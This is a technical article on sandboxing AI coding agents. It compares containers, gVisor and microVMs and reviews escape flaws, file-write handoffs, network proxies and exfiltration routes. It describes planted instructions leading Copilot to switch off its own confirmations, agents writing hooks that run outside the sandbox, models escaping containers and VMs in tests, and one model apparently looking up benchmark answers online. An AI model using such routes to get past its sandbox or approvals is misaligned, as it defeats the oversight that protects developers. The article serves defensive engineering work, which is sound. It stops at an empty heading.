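The two figures don't show that Claude Code's sandbox is better. Claude Code asked for approval before most commands when Anthropic reported its result, whereas some of Cursor's unsandboxed agents may already have been running with few prompts. Cursor also doesn't say whether its two groups had similar users and tasks. Neither company reports how much damage its sandbox prevented, so the figures are evidence only of convenience. The argument that a sandbox protects users rests on how it works and on accidents it would have stopped, such as the Codex home directory deletions.

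Nor did either company measure whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Where sandboxes get in the way

Cursor's sandboxed agents most often request approval for network access, which the web shop's date library needs. In Claude Code, the developer can allow the package registry once or permanently.

Docker, a common tool for running containers, is harder to use with a sandbox. The `docker` command sends its request to a background service that usually has extensive rights. That service was already running outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits don't apply to it. Anthropic warns that letting commands contact the service effectively gives them access to the whole host, and suggests running `docker` outside the sandbox. If the web shop's tests start a temporary database in Docker, the developer may have to approve running all the tests outside the sandbox, or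 start the database separately beforehand.

WSL2 has a similar problem with Windows programs, because it starts them by sending a request to Windows and the sandbox blocks that request. Watchman, which some JavaScript test tools use to detect changed files, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox either, although the test tool Jest can run without it.

Linux users may have to change system settings before the sandbox works. Bubblewrap needs permission to create user namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 restricts through AppArmor, a Linux security system. Both vendors recommend loading an AppArmor profile that exempts bubblewrap. Ubuntu 25.04 already includes one. If the profile doesn't work, OpenAI suggests turning off the restriction entirely, which would also remove it for every other program.

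Users have complained about these problems on Cursor's forum. One thread from early 2026 was titled "AI agent is sandboxed, cannot run tests or work with GitHub". A user wrote in the title of another thread that the sandbox was unavailable in a development container unless security options were disabled. These titles illustrate the problems but don't establish how common they are.

Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` mode lets its Linux sandbox run inside a Docker container that lacks the privileges the sandbox normally needs. Anthropic says the mode considerably weakens security and recommends it only when something else enforces isolation.

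## Containers, virtual machines and the strength of each boundary

A sandboxed command on the developer's machine uses the same kernel as everything else on it. A container or virtual machine gives the agent a separate environment with its own files and tools, which the developer can delete afterwards. How well that environment isolates the agent depends on which code a process inside it can reach, because a flaw in that code may let the process escape to the host, the machine that runs the environment.

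### What an escaping process has to defeat

Landlock and Seatbelt restrict an ordinary process on the host's kernel. The process can escape only through a gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel.

A **container** also changes what the process can see. The process gets its files from an image, a set of directories containing a program and the libraries it needs. A container runtime, usually runc in Docker, sets up the namespaces, limits memory and processor time, and starts the command, which then runs as a normal process on the host's kernel. Docker's standard seccomp filter blocks 44 of more than 300 system calls, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). The developer has to trust runc and all the kernel code behind the remaining calls.

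Google's **gVisor** adds a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls in place of the host's kernel. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts: the Sentry, which reimplements much of Linux, and the Gofer, which handles files for the Sentry. When a test runner opens a file, the Sentry receives the call and passes the request to the Gofer. An attacker has to break the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry may use. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, a filter limited the Sentry to 84 system calls. Google wrote most of gVisor in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels.

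A **virtual machine** uses processor features to run a complete second kernel, the guest kernel. Programs inside make their system calls to the guest kernel, so most never reach the host. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies a simulated disk, network card and other devices. To escape, an attacker typically takes over the guest kernel, then looks for a flaw in the monitor or the host's virtualization code. Every simulated device adds code that could contain such a flaw.

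A **microVM** has only a few simulated devices and a reduced guest kernel. Amazon developed Firecracker, the best-known microVM monitor, and uses it to run customers' code. A filter limits Firecracker itself to 55 system calls, so an attacker who takes over the monitor still has limited access to the host.

A **separate machine** shares neither a kernel nor a virtual machine monitor with the developer's computer. A process that takes over the separate machine can reach the developer only through the network, keys stored on that machine, or files the developer later copies back.

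### What each boundary costs

Amazon's engineers described Firecracker in a 2020 paper as a way to run short cloud programs, because traditional virtual machines started too slowly for them. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, and reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, starting a new microVM for each of 300 commands would add a minute to a coding session, while using one microVM for the whole session would add 0.2 seconds. For short commands, *Sandlock* aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds.

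Installing the software usually takes much longer than creating the boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a container whose image was not yet on the host took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking the layer with three large Python packages took 15.0 of those seconds, and starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1.

A snapshot, a saved copy of a container's memory with the packages already loaded, avoids most of this delay. Restoring one took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds in their tests, whereas loading the same packages from a prepared image took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds even with precompiled code. Across 50 snapshots, the restore time in seconds was about

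*t* = 0.32 + 0.0031*m*,

where *m* is the snapshot's size in megabytes. A 100-megabyte snapshot would therefore take about 0.6 seconds, and a 1,000-megabyte one about 3.4. Putting every possible package into a single snapshot would lose much of the benefit.

Developers also can't predict everything an agent will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 recorded sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent loaded new packages after its first turn, as the web-shop agent does with its date library. So a prepared environment may still need access to a package registry.

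Memory limits how many environments fit on one machine. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the default microVMs of E2B and Microsandbox had about half a gigabyte each, so ten of them could occupy around five gigabytes. A third product, Arrakis, gave its guest 19 gigabytes. *TideSand* (2026) measured agent sandboxes during tasks and found that they used the processor in bursts but kept their memory allocated in between. An agent waiting for the model's next answer therefore still takes up memory.

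gVisor slows down work that makes many system calls, because each call passes through the Sentry. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds to open a network connection and roughly 20% to 40% of overhead when reading files from start to end. Neither mattered much there, because the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model response. Software builds and tests may read thousands of files between responses, so developers would probably notice the overhead more. *Sandlock* adds that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor may not reproduce.

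Isolation also hides the agent from security monitoring software. Companies asked Anthropic why their software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The virtual machine appears on the host as a single process, and monitoring software running there can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

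### Escapes on record

On 5 November 2025, the maintainers of runc published three vulnerabilities in how it prepares a container's file system. Each could let a process escape from the container to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count 16 published vulnerabilities in runc's history and classify 13 of them as escapes. Several older ones came from the same area of the code as the November three.

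Their study compared five products on one Linux server with default settings. The table combines their measurements of the products with the flaws published from May 2024 to May 2026 for the engine underneath each. The system calls are those the engine's process made on the host during a repeated Python workload. The host details include the processor model and disk serial numbers, which can help an attacker identify the machine and choose a suitable flaw.

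| Product and engine | Boundary | Different host system calls used | Host details visible, of 28 | Published flaws | Actual or potential escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 62 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

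The last two columns make Firecracker look only slightly safer than runc because they leave out vulnerabilities in the host's kernel. Linux had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same period. Many are irrelevant to a given machine, but a process in a container may be able to exploit any that an ordinary program can trigger. In a microVM, the same flaw usually compromises only the guest kernel. gVisor keeps most of the calls that could trigger it from reaching the host's kernel.

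The microVM escapes were also less complete. One of Firecracker's two flaws could corrupt the monitor's memory, but nobody had published a working escape based on it. The other could overwrite files on the host. According to Cloud Hypervisor's advisory, an attacker could develop its flaw into a full escape. All three flaws appeared in 2026, so anyone who chose a microVM for its earlier, cleaner record has reason to reconsider.

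Libkrun's count of zero is weak evidence that it is safe. Its developers don't run a fuzzer, a program that searches for bugs by feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the most likely explanation for the zero is that few people have looked for flaws, so they leave libkrun out of their ranking.

A fix helps only once it reaches the installed product. The runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor projects released patches on the day they announced the flaws. But when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked the self-hosted version of E2B, its default Firecracker release had not changed for 399 days. Ubuntu judged the November runc fixes too intrusive to add to the older package in its archive, while Docker's packages included them, so two developers with apparently identical containers could have had different protection.

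Capable models make these delays more dangerous. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in each of 18 container set-ups. The strongest model they tested escaped from every set-up at least once. Because the weaknesses were planted, this result doesn't show how often a patched and carefully configured container would fail.

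Virtual machines can fail too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine on a developer's computer when told to try. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface" for such a model. A reader commenting on his post quotes another passage, in which the model froze a machine running Firecracker but did not escape.

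One tester ran that experiment with a model built for security work, and a coding agent fixing a test isn't instructed to break out. The different outcomes are still consistent with the argument for microVMs, because Firecracker exposes far fewer simulated devices than the general-purpose virtual machine did.

### Settings that cancel the boundary

Many containers fail to contain anything because of the settings used to start them. Attackers don't need an undiscovered flaw to escape them, and an agent can do damage without trying to escape.

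The clearest example is mounting Docker's socket, which means making the file that programs use to reach Docker's background service available inside the container. Developers do this so that tests can start other containers, but it opens the same route to the whole host as letting a sandboxed command contact the service.

A privileged container has nearly all the rights of the host's administrator. People use this option when a program won't otherwise work, and products can build it in. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona's self-hosted version made every sandbox privileged, which switched off Docker's standard system-call filter and another layer of protection. Anyone hosting it had to change Daytona's source code to restore them. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* lists privileged containers and exposed Docker sockets among common configuration errors.

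Mounting the home directory in a container or microVM gives the agent access to the developer's real files, even if the kernel boundary holds. If Codex had been running in either one with the home directory mounted as writable, its mistaken deletion would have destroyed the same data. Mounting the directory as read-only prevents deletion, but the agent can still read any keys stored there.

Claude Cowork has an intermediate setting that lets the agent read and write but not delete. Its virtual machine can access only the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. Anthropic warns that software must follow any links in a path before checking it, because a link inside an approved folder may lead outside it. A missed link of this kind caused the loss of the 48,218 files.

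Passing the host's credentials into the container, for example by copying all environment variables, has the same weakness, because a key works just as well inside a container as outside. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine only a limited token for each session.

### What developers can use in 2026

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies 22 sandboxes for agents. Twelve run the agent's work on a separate kernel, and most of the others use containers or operating-system restrictions.

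| Option | Boundary | Where it runs | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development container | Container | The developer's machine | Folders, sockets and keys that the project's configuration passes in |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | The developer's machine | Folders shared with the host; the source code is not public |
| Apple's `container` tool | A small virtual machine for each container | A Mac | Folders shared with the host |
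| Microsandbox, SmolVM, Shuru, VibeBox | MicroVM | The developer's machine | How recently the project updated its engine |
| E2B, Vercel Sandbox | MicroVM | The provider's machines | Which code and keys to upload |
| Daytona | Container or microVM | The provider's machines | Which of the two boundaries applies |

A development container is the easiest choice for a project that already has one. A configuration file in the repository lists the image, tools and mounts, and the code editor connects to the container. Anthropic publishes an example so that Claude Code can run without a person approving each action. But a stranger may have written the configuration file in a downloaded project, so the developer should read it before starting the container.

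On a Mac, Docker Desktop and similar programs run all Linux containers inside one Linux virtual machine. A process that escapes its container therefore reaches that virtual machine first, not macOS, but it can still access the other containers and any Mac folders shared with the virtual machine. Apple's container tool runs each container in its own virtual machine, which separates the containers from each other.

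Rented sandboxes keep an escaped process away from the developer's computer, but the provider receives a copy of the code. The customer also can't always check which patches the provider has applied. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could see the Firecracker version in E2B's self-hosted software, but not in its cloud service.

Convenience probably influences people's choice of sandbox more often than the strength of its boundary does. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Most of these respondents were his own professional and university contacts, and he treats their answers as anecdotal. They complained about sharing files with the sandbox and having to set up their tools and logins again. Prasakis also ran 23 tests of features that address such complaints. Docker Sandboxes and his own product, SideKernel, scored highest among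 the local microVMs he compared. The tests check whether each feature exists but don't measure how pleasant it is to use.

Anthropic had to weaken Cowork's strict original design for practical reasons. The entire agent first ran inside the virtual machine, where no outside component could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong, so Anthropic moved the harness onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local tool servers onto the host, partly because some had to connect to other programs there. As in Claude Code, the boundary therefore doesn't cover these servers.

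### Matching the boundary to the threat

The developer should begin with what goes into the environment, because everything mounted or passed in is exposed whatever the boundary. The strength of the boundary can then depend on who might try to get out:

- For mistakes by an agent working on trusted code, an operating-system sandbox or an ordinary container is enough.
- For packages, web pages or repositories from strangers, the agent should have a separate kernel, either a microVM or gVisor.
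- For code that is known to be hostile, or a model told to look for security flaws, the work belongs on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable and has little or no network access.

According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is stricter and recommends a virtual machine as the minimum for strong isolation, with a container inside it to remove privileges the work doesn't need. That is sensible for a company that routinely runs strangers' code, but a well-configured container is still a large improvement for a developer who would otherwise have no sandbox.

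The script that deleted Guillemot's home directory is a good test of the rule for accidents. A container would have protected his files as well as a microVM, with less overhead, because the script made an ordinary request to delete files and never tried to exploit the kernel. If he had mounted the home directory with write access, neither would have protected it.

Suppose an attacker has put hostile code in the web shop's date library. In a container, that code could take over the developer's whole machine through one suitable flaw in the host's kernel, whereas in a microVM it would usually need one flaw in the guest kernel and another in the monitor. Against such an attacker, the microVM is worth its extra memory and start-up time, provided that it offers no easier way out.

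If the developer has passed the key for the code-hosting server into the environment, hostile code can use it without escaping. If the environment contains private files and can reach a server that accepts uploads, the code can send the files there, as happened in Cowork without any breakout from the virtual machine. Removing the key and the private files therefore takes priority over strengthening the boundary.

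## Writes that take effect outside the sandbox

A sandbox, container or microVM limits a process while it runs, but the files the process writes remain afterwards. If a program outside the boundary later runs one of those files or reads it as configuration, that program acts with the developer's full rights. A microVM doesn't prevent this if the developer has mounted the project folder in it, because programs on the host have access to the same files.

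*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven ways past the limits of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent didn't have to break the sandbox directly. In one, it changed the interpreter in a Python virtual environment, a folder that gives a project its own Python set-up. Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, then ran that interpreter while checking which versions of Python were available. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

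Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors this kind of handoff, and their demonstrations don't show how often real attackers use it. Other evidence supports their claim that the problem exists. Cymulate, also a security vendor, reports the same pattern in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, where the planted code runs when the tool next starts. *Takedown* (2025) had already found 15 security issues in eight coding agents and attributed them mainly to weak policies, such as allowing file operations outside the workspace, and to programming mistakes.

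### Which files run, and when

| File | Where it is | What uses it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Shell start-up files, such as `.zshrc` | Home directory, outside the workspace | The shell, when the developer opens a terminal |
| Git hooks | Usually `.git`, inside the workspace | Git, at set points such as a commit or a push |
| Git configuration | `.git` for the project; the home directory for personal settings | Git, whenever it runs; some settings name another program to start |
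| Editor settings and tasks | A project folder such as `.vscode`; personal settings are outside | The editor, when it opens the project or the developer starts a task |
| Package scripts | `package.json`, inside the workspace | npm, when it installs, tests or builds the project |
| Scheduled jobs | The schedule is usually outside; the scripts it starts may be inside | The operating system, at the set time |
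| The agent's permission settings and hooks | A project folder such as `.claude` or `.codex`; personal settings are outside | The harness, usually at its next start |

A sandbox that allows writes only in the workspace protects shell start-up files, unless the developer has made more of the home directory writable. Anthropic warns against that and against allowing writes to directories where the shell looks for programs. Personal Git settings need the same protection. NVIDIA points out that they can contain web addresses, and changing one could send private data to an attacker.

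Files inside the workspace are harder to protect because the agent works in the same directory. Git's files are a particular problem because editors run Git in the background. In another of the Cursor flaws, the editor's Git extension started a program through altered Git settings without the developer typing a Git command. Similarly, if the web shop's computer runs a report script from the project every night, an agent that can edit the script can change what the scheduled job does without touching the schedule.

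Hooks also make an agent's settings file executable, because the harness runs them without relying on the model's judgment, as *YUL* (2026) points out. A developer might use one to format code after each edit. An agent that can add a hook can make the harness run a command, and in Claude Code that command runs outside the sandbox.

### Agents that could change their own limits

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent could write to files in the workspace without approval, and one of those files controlled whether it needed approval for other actions. Embrace The Red's security blog post *GitHub Copilot* demonstrates the flaw (CVE-2025-53773). Instructions planted in a source file led the agent to switch off all confirmations. The change took effect immediately, and the agent could then run commands on the developer's machine.

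The blog reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives 17.14.12 as the first safe version of Visual Studio 2022 in the affected series. The blog recommends that a person approve every file change before the agent makes it. That would have stopped the attack if the person read the approval prompts. However, requiring approval only for files that control permissions would cause far fewer interruptions.

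Codex had a different flaw, in the code that set the sandbox's boundary. According to *CVE-2025-59532* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat the directory named in the model's tool call as the writable area, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. The agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission, although the block on network access still worked. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 by basing the boundary on the user's starting folder.

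Cursor had the same kind of flaw until version 3.0. *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says an agent could use the flaw to overwrite the helper program for Cursor's sandbox, so that later commands ran without limits.

Some harnesses have also protected existing settings files but let the agent create missing ones. NVD's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) describes this flaw in Cursor, which required approval before the agent edited a hidden configuration file but not before it created one. If a project had no file listing its MCP servers, planted instructions could lead the agent to create one and run code on the developer's machine. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9.

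Claude Code's Linux sandbox later had a similar gap. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725* explains that the sandbox didn't protect the project's main settings file if the file was missing at start-up. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file with hooks that Claude Code would run with the developer's rights after a restart. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

### Read-only paths in a writable workspace

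One defence is to keep these files read-only even though the agent can write to the folder around them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's `workspace-write` mode does this for `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`, including everything inside them. If `.git` is a file that points to the real Git directory, Codex protects that directory too. Until version 3.0.0, Cursor's path rules missed Git data reached through such a file.

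The same page says Codex protects `.agents` and `.codex` when they exist as directories. On Linux, the sandbox also blocks protected paths that don't exist yet, according to *linux sandbox*, a technical description of the Codex code. This avoids the mistake that Cursor and Claude Code made with missing settings files.

Codex's standard list of protected paths does not include `.vscode`, `.devcontainer` or `package.json`. Developers can protect more paths with a permission profile, and OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example that makes `.devcontainer` read-only. But these profiles are still in beta and don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any loaded configuration file sets `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile, so a developer could believe a folder is protected when it isn't.

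The location of the writable folder also matters. OpenAI documents the protection for a `.git` directly inside a writable folder. But its sample configuration for its own staff makes `~/development` writable, and that folder probably contains many projects, each with its own `.git` one level further down. A developer who copies that setting should check that those directories are protected too. Codex's `sandbox` command runs any command under its limits, so the developer can use it to try creating a harmless file in one of them.

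In Claude Code, a deny rule for edits is a better choice for a sensitive file than the sandbox's `denyWrite` setting, which covers only shell commands. The deny rule covers the built-in editing tools, and Claude Code also adds the rule's path to the sandbox's limits for shell commands.

Developers who use several agents on one project have to protect each agent's settings from the others. Embrace The Red warned in 2025 that one agent could overwrite another's configuration. Cohen and colleagues later found that Cursor took hooks from a project's `.claude` folder and ran them outside its sandbox, a flaw that Cursor patched in version 3.0.0.

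### Checking where a path really leads

If a symbolic link in the workspace leads to the developer's `.zshrc`, the link's path looks harmless, but writing through it changes the start-up file. The harness therefore has to resolve the path (follow every link to the real location) before it checks the write.

Cursor resolved paths before writing to them, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), versions before 3.0 fell back to the original path when resolution failed and wrote to it without approval. An agent could deliberately cause that failure. A safe check blocks the write, or at least asks the user, whenever it can't determine where the path leads.

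Claude Code had a flaw that came from running its shell inside a sandbox and its file tools outside it. Before version 2.1.64, a sandboxed command could create a link to a place outside the workspace, and Claude Code's own process could then follow the link and write there without prompting the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861*, neither the command nor the process alone could have written outside the workspace.

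Even a correct check can be out of date if another process changes the link before the write. Kernel-enforced limits avoid this problem because they apply to the write itself. This is another reason to put the whole harness, including its file tools, inside a boundary.

These flaws can also make shell start-up files writable again. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a July advisory for Claude Code, which mishandled Git worktrees (extra working copies of a repository). An attacker could overwrite a start-up file in the home directory and so run code outside the macOS sandbox. To exploit the flaw reliably, the attacker needed the user to download a malicious repository and run Claude Code.

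### Trust prompts, protected settings and host programs

Codex may open a new folder in read-only mode until the user confirms they trust it. This gives the user a chance to look for hooks and tasks in a stranger's project before anything runs. It protects much less against files the agent writes later, because the user has already trusted the folder.

Google and Pillar disagree about how much protection comes from asking developers whether they trust a repository. Google downgraded both Antigravity findings as difficult to exploit, in one case because the attack relied on social engineering or on the developer trusting a repository with planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch them and that Pillar considers trusting a poisoned repository an everyday risk. Pillar's argument is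 stronger, because developers constantly download unfamiliar projects and people often accept prompts without reading them. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent, and requiring approval when an agent changes something that the host will run automatically.

Permission settings are safer where the agent can't change them. A personal settings file in the home directory is enough if the sandbox works and covers every tool that can write. A managed file that only an administrator can change is more secure, because the agent has at most the developer's rights. OpenAI uses a managed file to rule out full access for its own staff, so a changed project file can't turn full access on. But managed settings for Codex don't affect Git hooks or editor tasks, because other programs run those.

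Vendors can also restrict the programs that read the files. Cohen and colleagues advise running an editor's helpers under the same limits as the agent where possible. The harness needs restricting too, since Li found that at start-up Codex ran a repository-configured filter program outside the sandbox. Restricting an editor's extensions is a lot of work when there are dozens from different authors, and some need access that a sandbox would block. Read-only paths are easier to introduce, but they protect only the files that someone has listed.

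### The test script that is harmless until the developer runs it

A list of protected paths can't include every file that later runs, because the agent has to change source files and tests to do its job. Suppose the web-shop agent decides that old cached data is making the date tests unreliable. It adds a clean-up step to the test script, but the path is wrong, and the step deletes the folder that contains all the developer's projects.

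When the agent runs `npm test`, the kernel blocks deletions outside the workspace. It would still allow deletions inside the workspace, but suppose the script tries to delete the other projects first and stops deleting at the first error. Like many clean-up scripts, it doesn't treat that error as a failure, so the tests pass and the agent reports that the bug is fixed. Later, the developer runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal to confirm the fix. The script now runs with the developer's permissions and deletes the other projects.

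The protected paths are unchanged, there is no symbolic link, the developer trusted the project weeks ago, and the command is the same one that ran safely before. The useful evidence is in the changed script and the sandbox's record of refused actions. Anthropic recommends reviewing attempted sandbox violations, though mainly to learn what access Claude Code needs. Here, the refused deletion would have been a clear warning. On macOS, Codex's `sandbox` command can also log refusals, so the developer could run the tests through it before running them anywhere else.

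A clean log is less reassuring if the change came from an attacker, because planted instructions could lead the agent to add code that does nothing in the sandbox but sends out the developer's keys when it runs elsewhere. The developer would have to find that code by reading the changes, which is difficult if the agent has edited forty files and the harmful part looks like normal test setup.

Git's list of changes can also be incomplete. Developers usually have Git ignore installed packages and virtual environments, so an altered interpreter like the one in the Cursor case might not appear. Changes to Git's own hooks and configuration don't appear either. It is safer to transfer only the reviewed source changes to a clean copy of the project and reinstall the packages there.

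If the developer also runs the tests in the sandbox or a disposable container, the bad clean-up step fails every time instead of deleting the other projects. The build server may run the test script as soon as someone pushes the branch, before a colleague has read it. If that server holds deployment keys, the review has to come before the push, or the first test run has to happen on a server without those keys.

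Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". In the web-shop example, the sandbox prevented the first deletion and left a script that the developer could inspect before running it. It gave no protection once the developer ran that script outside the sandbox.

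## Limits on network access

The web-shop agent needs the network twice, to download the date library and to push the branch, but without a limit its commands can reach every server the developer can. NVIDIA's security team considers it mandatory to limit egress (network traffic leaving the agent's environment), because an open connection lets malicious code send out private data or give an attacker remote control of the machine. The limits range from no network access to open access with a log. They depend on file limits to keep a process from regaining network access through a startup file.

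### From no network to open access

The strictest design gives the agent's commands no network access. This is Codex's default on the developer's machine. The harness can still contact the model because it runs outside the sandbox. Codex can also still search the web through OpenAI's stored index of pages, so an agent whose commands are offline can still read text written by strangers.

A looser design allows network access during set-up and removes it before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex's cloud service copies the project into a container, runs the developer's set-up script with internet access and then applies a separate internet setting for the agent, which is off by default. With access off, the agent can still use the packages the script installed, but its commands can't upload anything, even if it follows a planted instruction.

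Set-up is less protected. OpenAI makes an environment's stored secrets available only during set-up, when the internet is fully open, so a malicious installation script could read the secrets and send them out. A program started during set-up could also keep a connection open afterwards. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, prevent this by closing every existing connection before the agent's first command.

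If the agent needs to reach some servers while it works, a domain proxy can relay traffic only to servers on an approved list. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can also limit what the agent does on each server, for example by allowing downloads but not uploads.

Open access with logging blocks nothing. A log can help a company investigate a leak, but it can't bring the data back. The agent may also use open access in ways nobody intended. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites an experiment at Cursor on a programming benchmark whose solutions are available online. After the researchers removed the projects' Git history and restricted the network to package registries, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, presumably because it could no longer look up the answers.

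Logging is more useful for preparing an allowlist. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has a mode that records the requests a policy would block but lets them through. A team could run typical tasks on trusted code in this mode to see which servers the tasks need.

### One request through a domain proxy

Claude Code's sandbox and Codex both offer a domain proxy. When the web-shop agent runs `npm install`, the request goes through these steps:

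1. The sandbox removes npm's direct route to the network. In Claude Code, Anthropic leaves only a socket, a local connection point, which leads to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. npm asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`. It usually finds the proxy through environment variables.
3. The proxy compares that name with its list. In Codex, `api.example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches any subdomain, and a deny entry overrides every allow entry.
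4. If the list allows the host, the proxy connects to it and relays the data. If the list denies it, the proxy refuses. For a host that isn't on the list, the proxy can ask the user, as Anthropic's does.
5. npm receives the package or an error. Codex's proxy returns a refusal with a reason, so the program doesn't have to wait for a reply that will never come.

The proxy limits network access only if the sandbox also removes the direct route. *Arctic-SWE* describes proxy configuration as "connectivity, not containment." The model can see the environment variables that configure the proxy and unset them, as it could in Codex's first Windows sandbox. If the proxy is the only route, a program that ignores the variables fails to connect.

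In Codex, a developer who sets `network_access = true` to fix a failed installation gives every sandboxed command unrestricted network access. The domain list takes effect only if the developer also enables the `network_proxy` feature.

Allowlists identify services by name because their IP addresses change, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out. The paper recommends that sandboxes normally have no outside access, and that any task needing it should trigger an approval and connect through a proxy that inspects its traffic.

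*Silent Egress* (2026) tested a domain allowlist against planted instructions that told an agent to contact an attacker's server. The allowlist blocked every attempt, while combined defenses in the prompt let more than half succeed. This was an easy test for the allowlist because the attacker's server was clearly not on it. An attacker who knows the list would look for a way to use an allowed server.

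### What the proxy can't see in encrypted traffic

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, which `https` addresses use. The proxy can see the host's name and measure how much data passes, but it can't read the rest of the address, the content or the request's method, such as GET, which fetches data, or POST and PUT, which usually send it. Downloading a package from a registry can therefore look much like publishing one there.

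The proxy also relies on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the list through domain fronting, in which the program gives the proxy an allowed name but addresses the encrypted request to another site. This works only if the same service delivers traffic for both sites. Anthropic recommends a custom decrypting proxy to anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

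To let the proxy decrypt traffic, an administrator installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy reads each request, applies its rules and opens its own encrypted connection to the server. The rules in *Avalon-M1* can then match the host, path and method. OpenAI says a later version of Codex's proxy can also match query parameters and headers.

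A proxy that decrypts traffic can read every password and key that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. Programs that don't accept the added certificate also stop working. The sandbox in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) checks only host names. The paper acknowledges that this is shallower than checking methods and paths, but it means the proxy doesn't see the content.

Codex's proxy has a "limited" mode that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are normally used for reading. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026) says that this mode blocks encrypted requests unless decryption is on, but its security notes say the method limit doesn't apply to encrypted traffic. A team that relies on this mode should test it with a harmless upload.

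Even a GET request can carry data out, because the program can put the data in the URL it requests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) found that stolen data could be hidden in web requests that looked relevant to the task. It proposes a host allowlist and limits on each tool's traffic volume and on random-looking text in URLs. A volume limit would slow the theft of a large codebase, but not of a 40-character key, which fits in a single request.

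### How data leaves through an allowed domain

Allowing a domain lets an agent send data to anyone who can receive it there. Package registries let anyone with an account publish a package. Code hosts let users create repositories, post comments and share snippets, and cloud storage services accept files for any customer. Removing the developer's keys doesn't prevent such uploads, because malicious code can include the attacker's own account key, as the planted file did in the Claude Cowork attack.

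Vendors' ready-made lists contain many such services. Codex cloud's "Common dependencies" preset, which had 71 domains when Willison checked in June 2025, includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `npmjs.org`. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes `storage.googleapis.com` and `*.amazonaws.com`, where any Google or Amazon cloud customer can store files. These services are presumably on the list because package managers and build tools sometimes download files from them.

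A company can narrow network access with a proxy built for a particular service. Anthropic sends GitHub traffic from its cloud sessions through one. The proxy allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session and rejects branch deletions. It doesn't restrict which branches the agent can push to, so a company that wants that limit has to set it in GitHub.

A company can run a package registry mirror that allows downloads but not uploads, and remove the public registry from the allowlist. The agent can still download a malicious package through the mirror, but it can't publish stolen files there.

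### Name lookup needs its own limit

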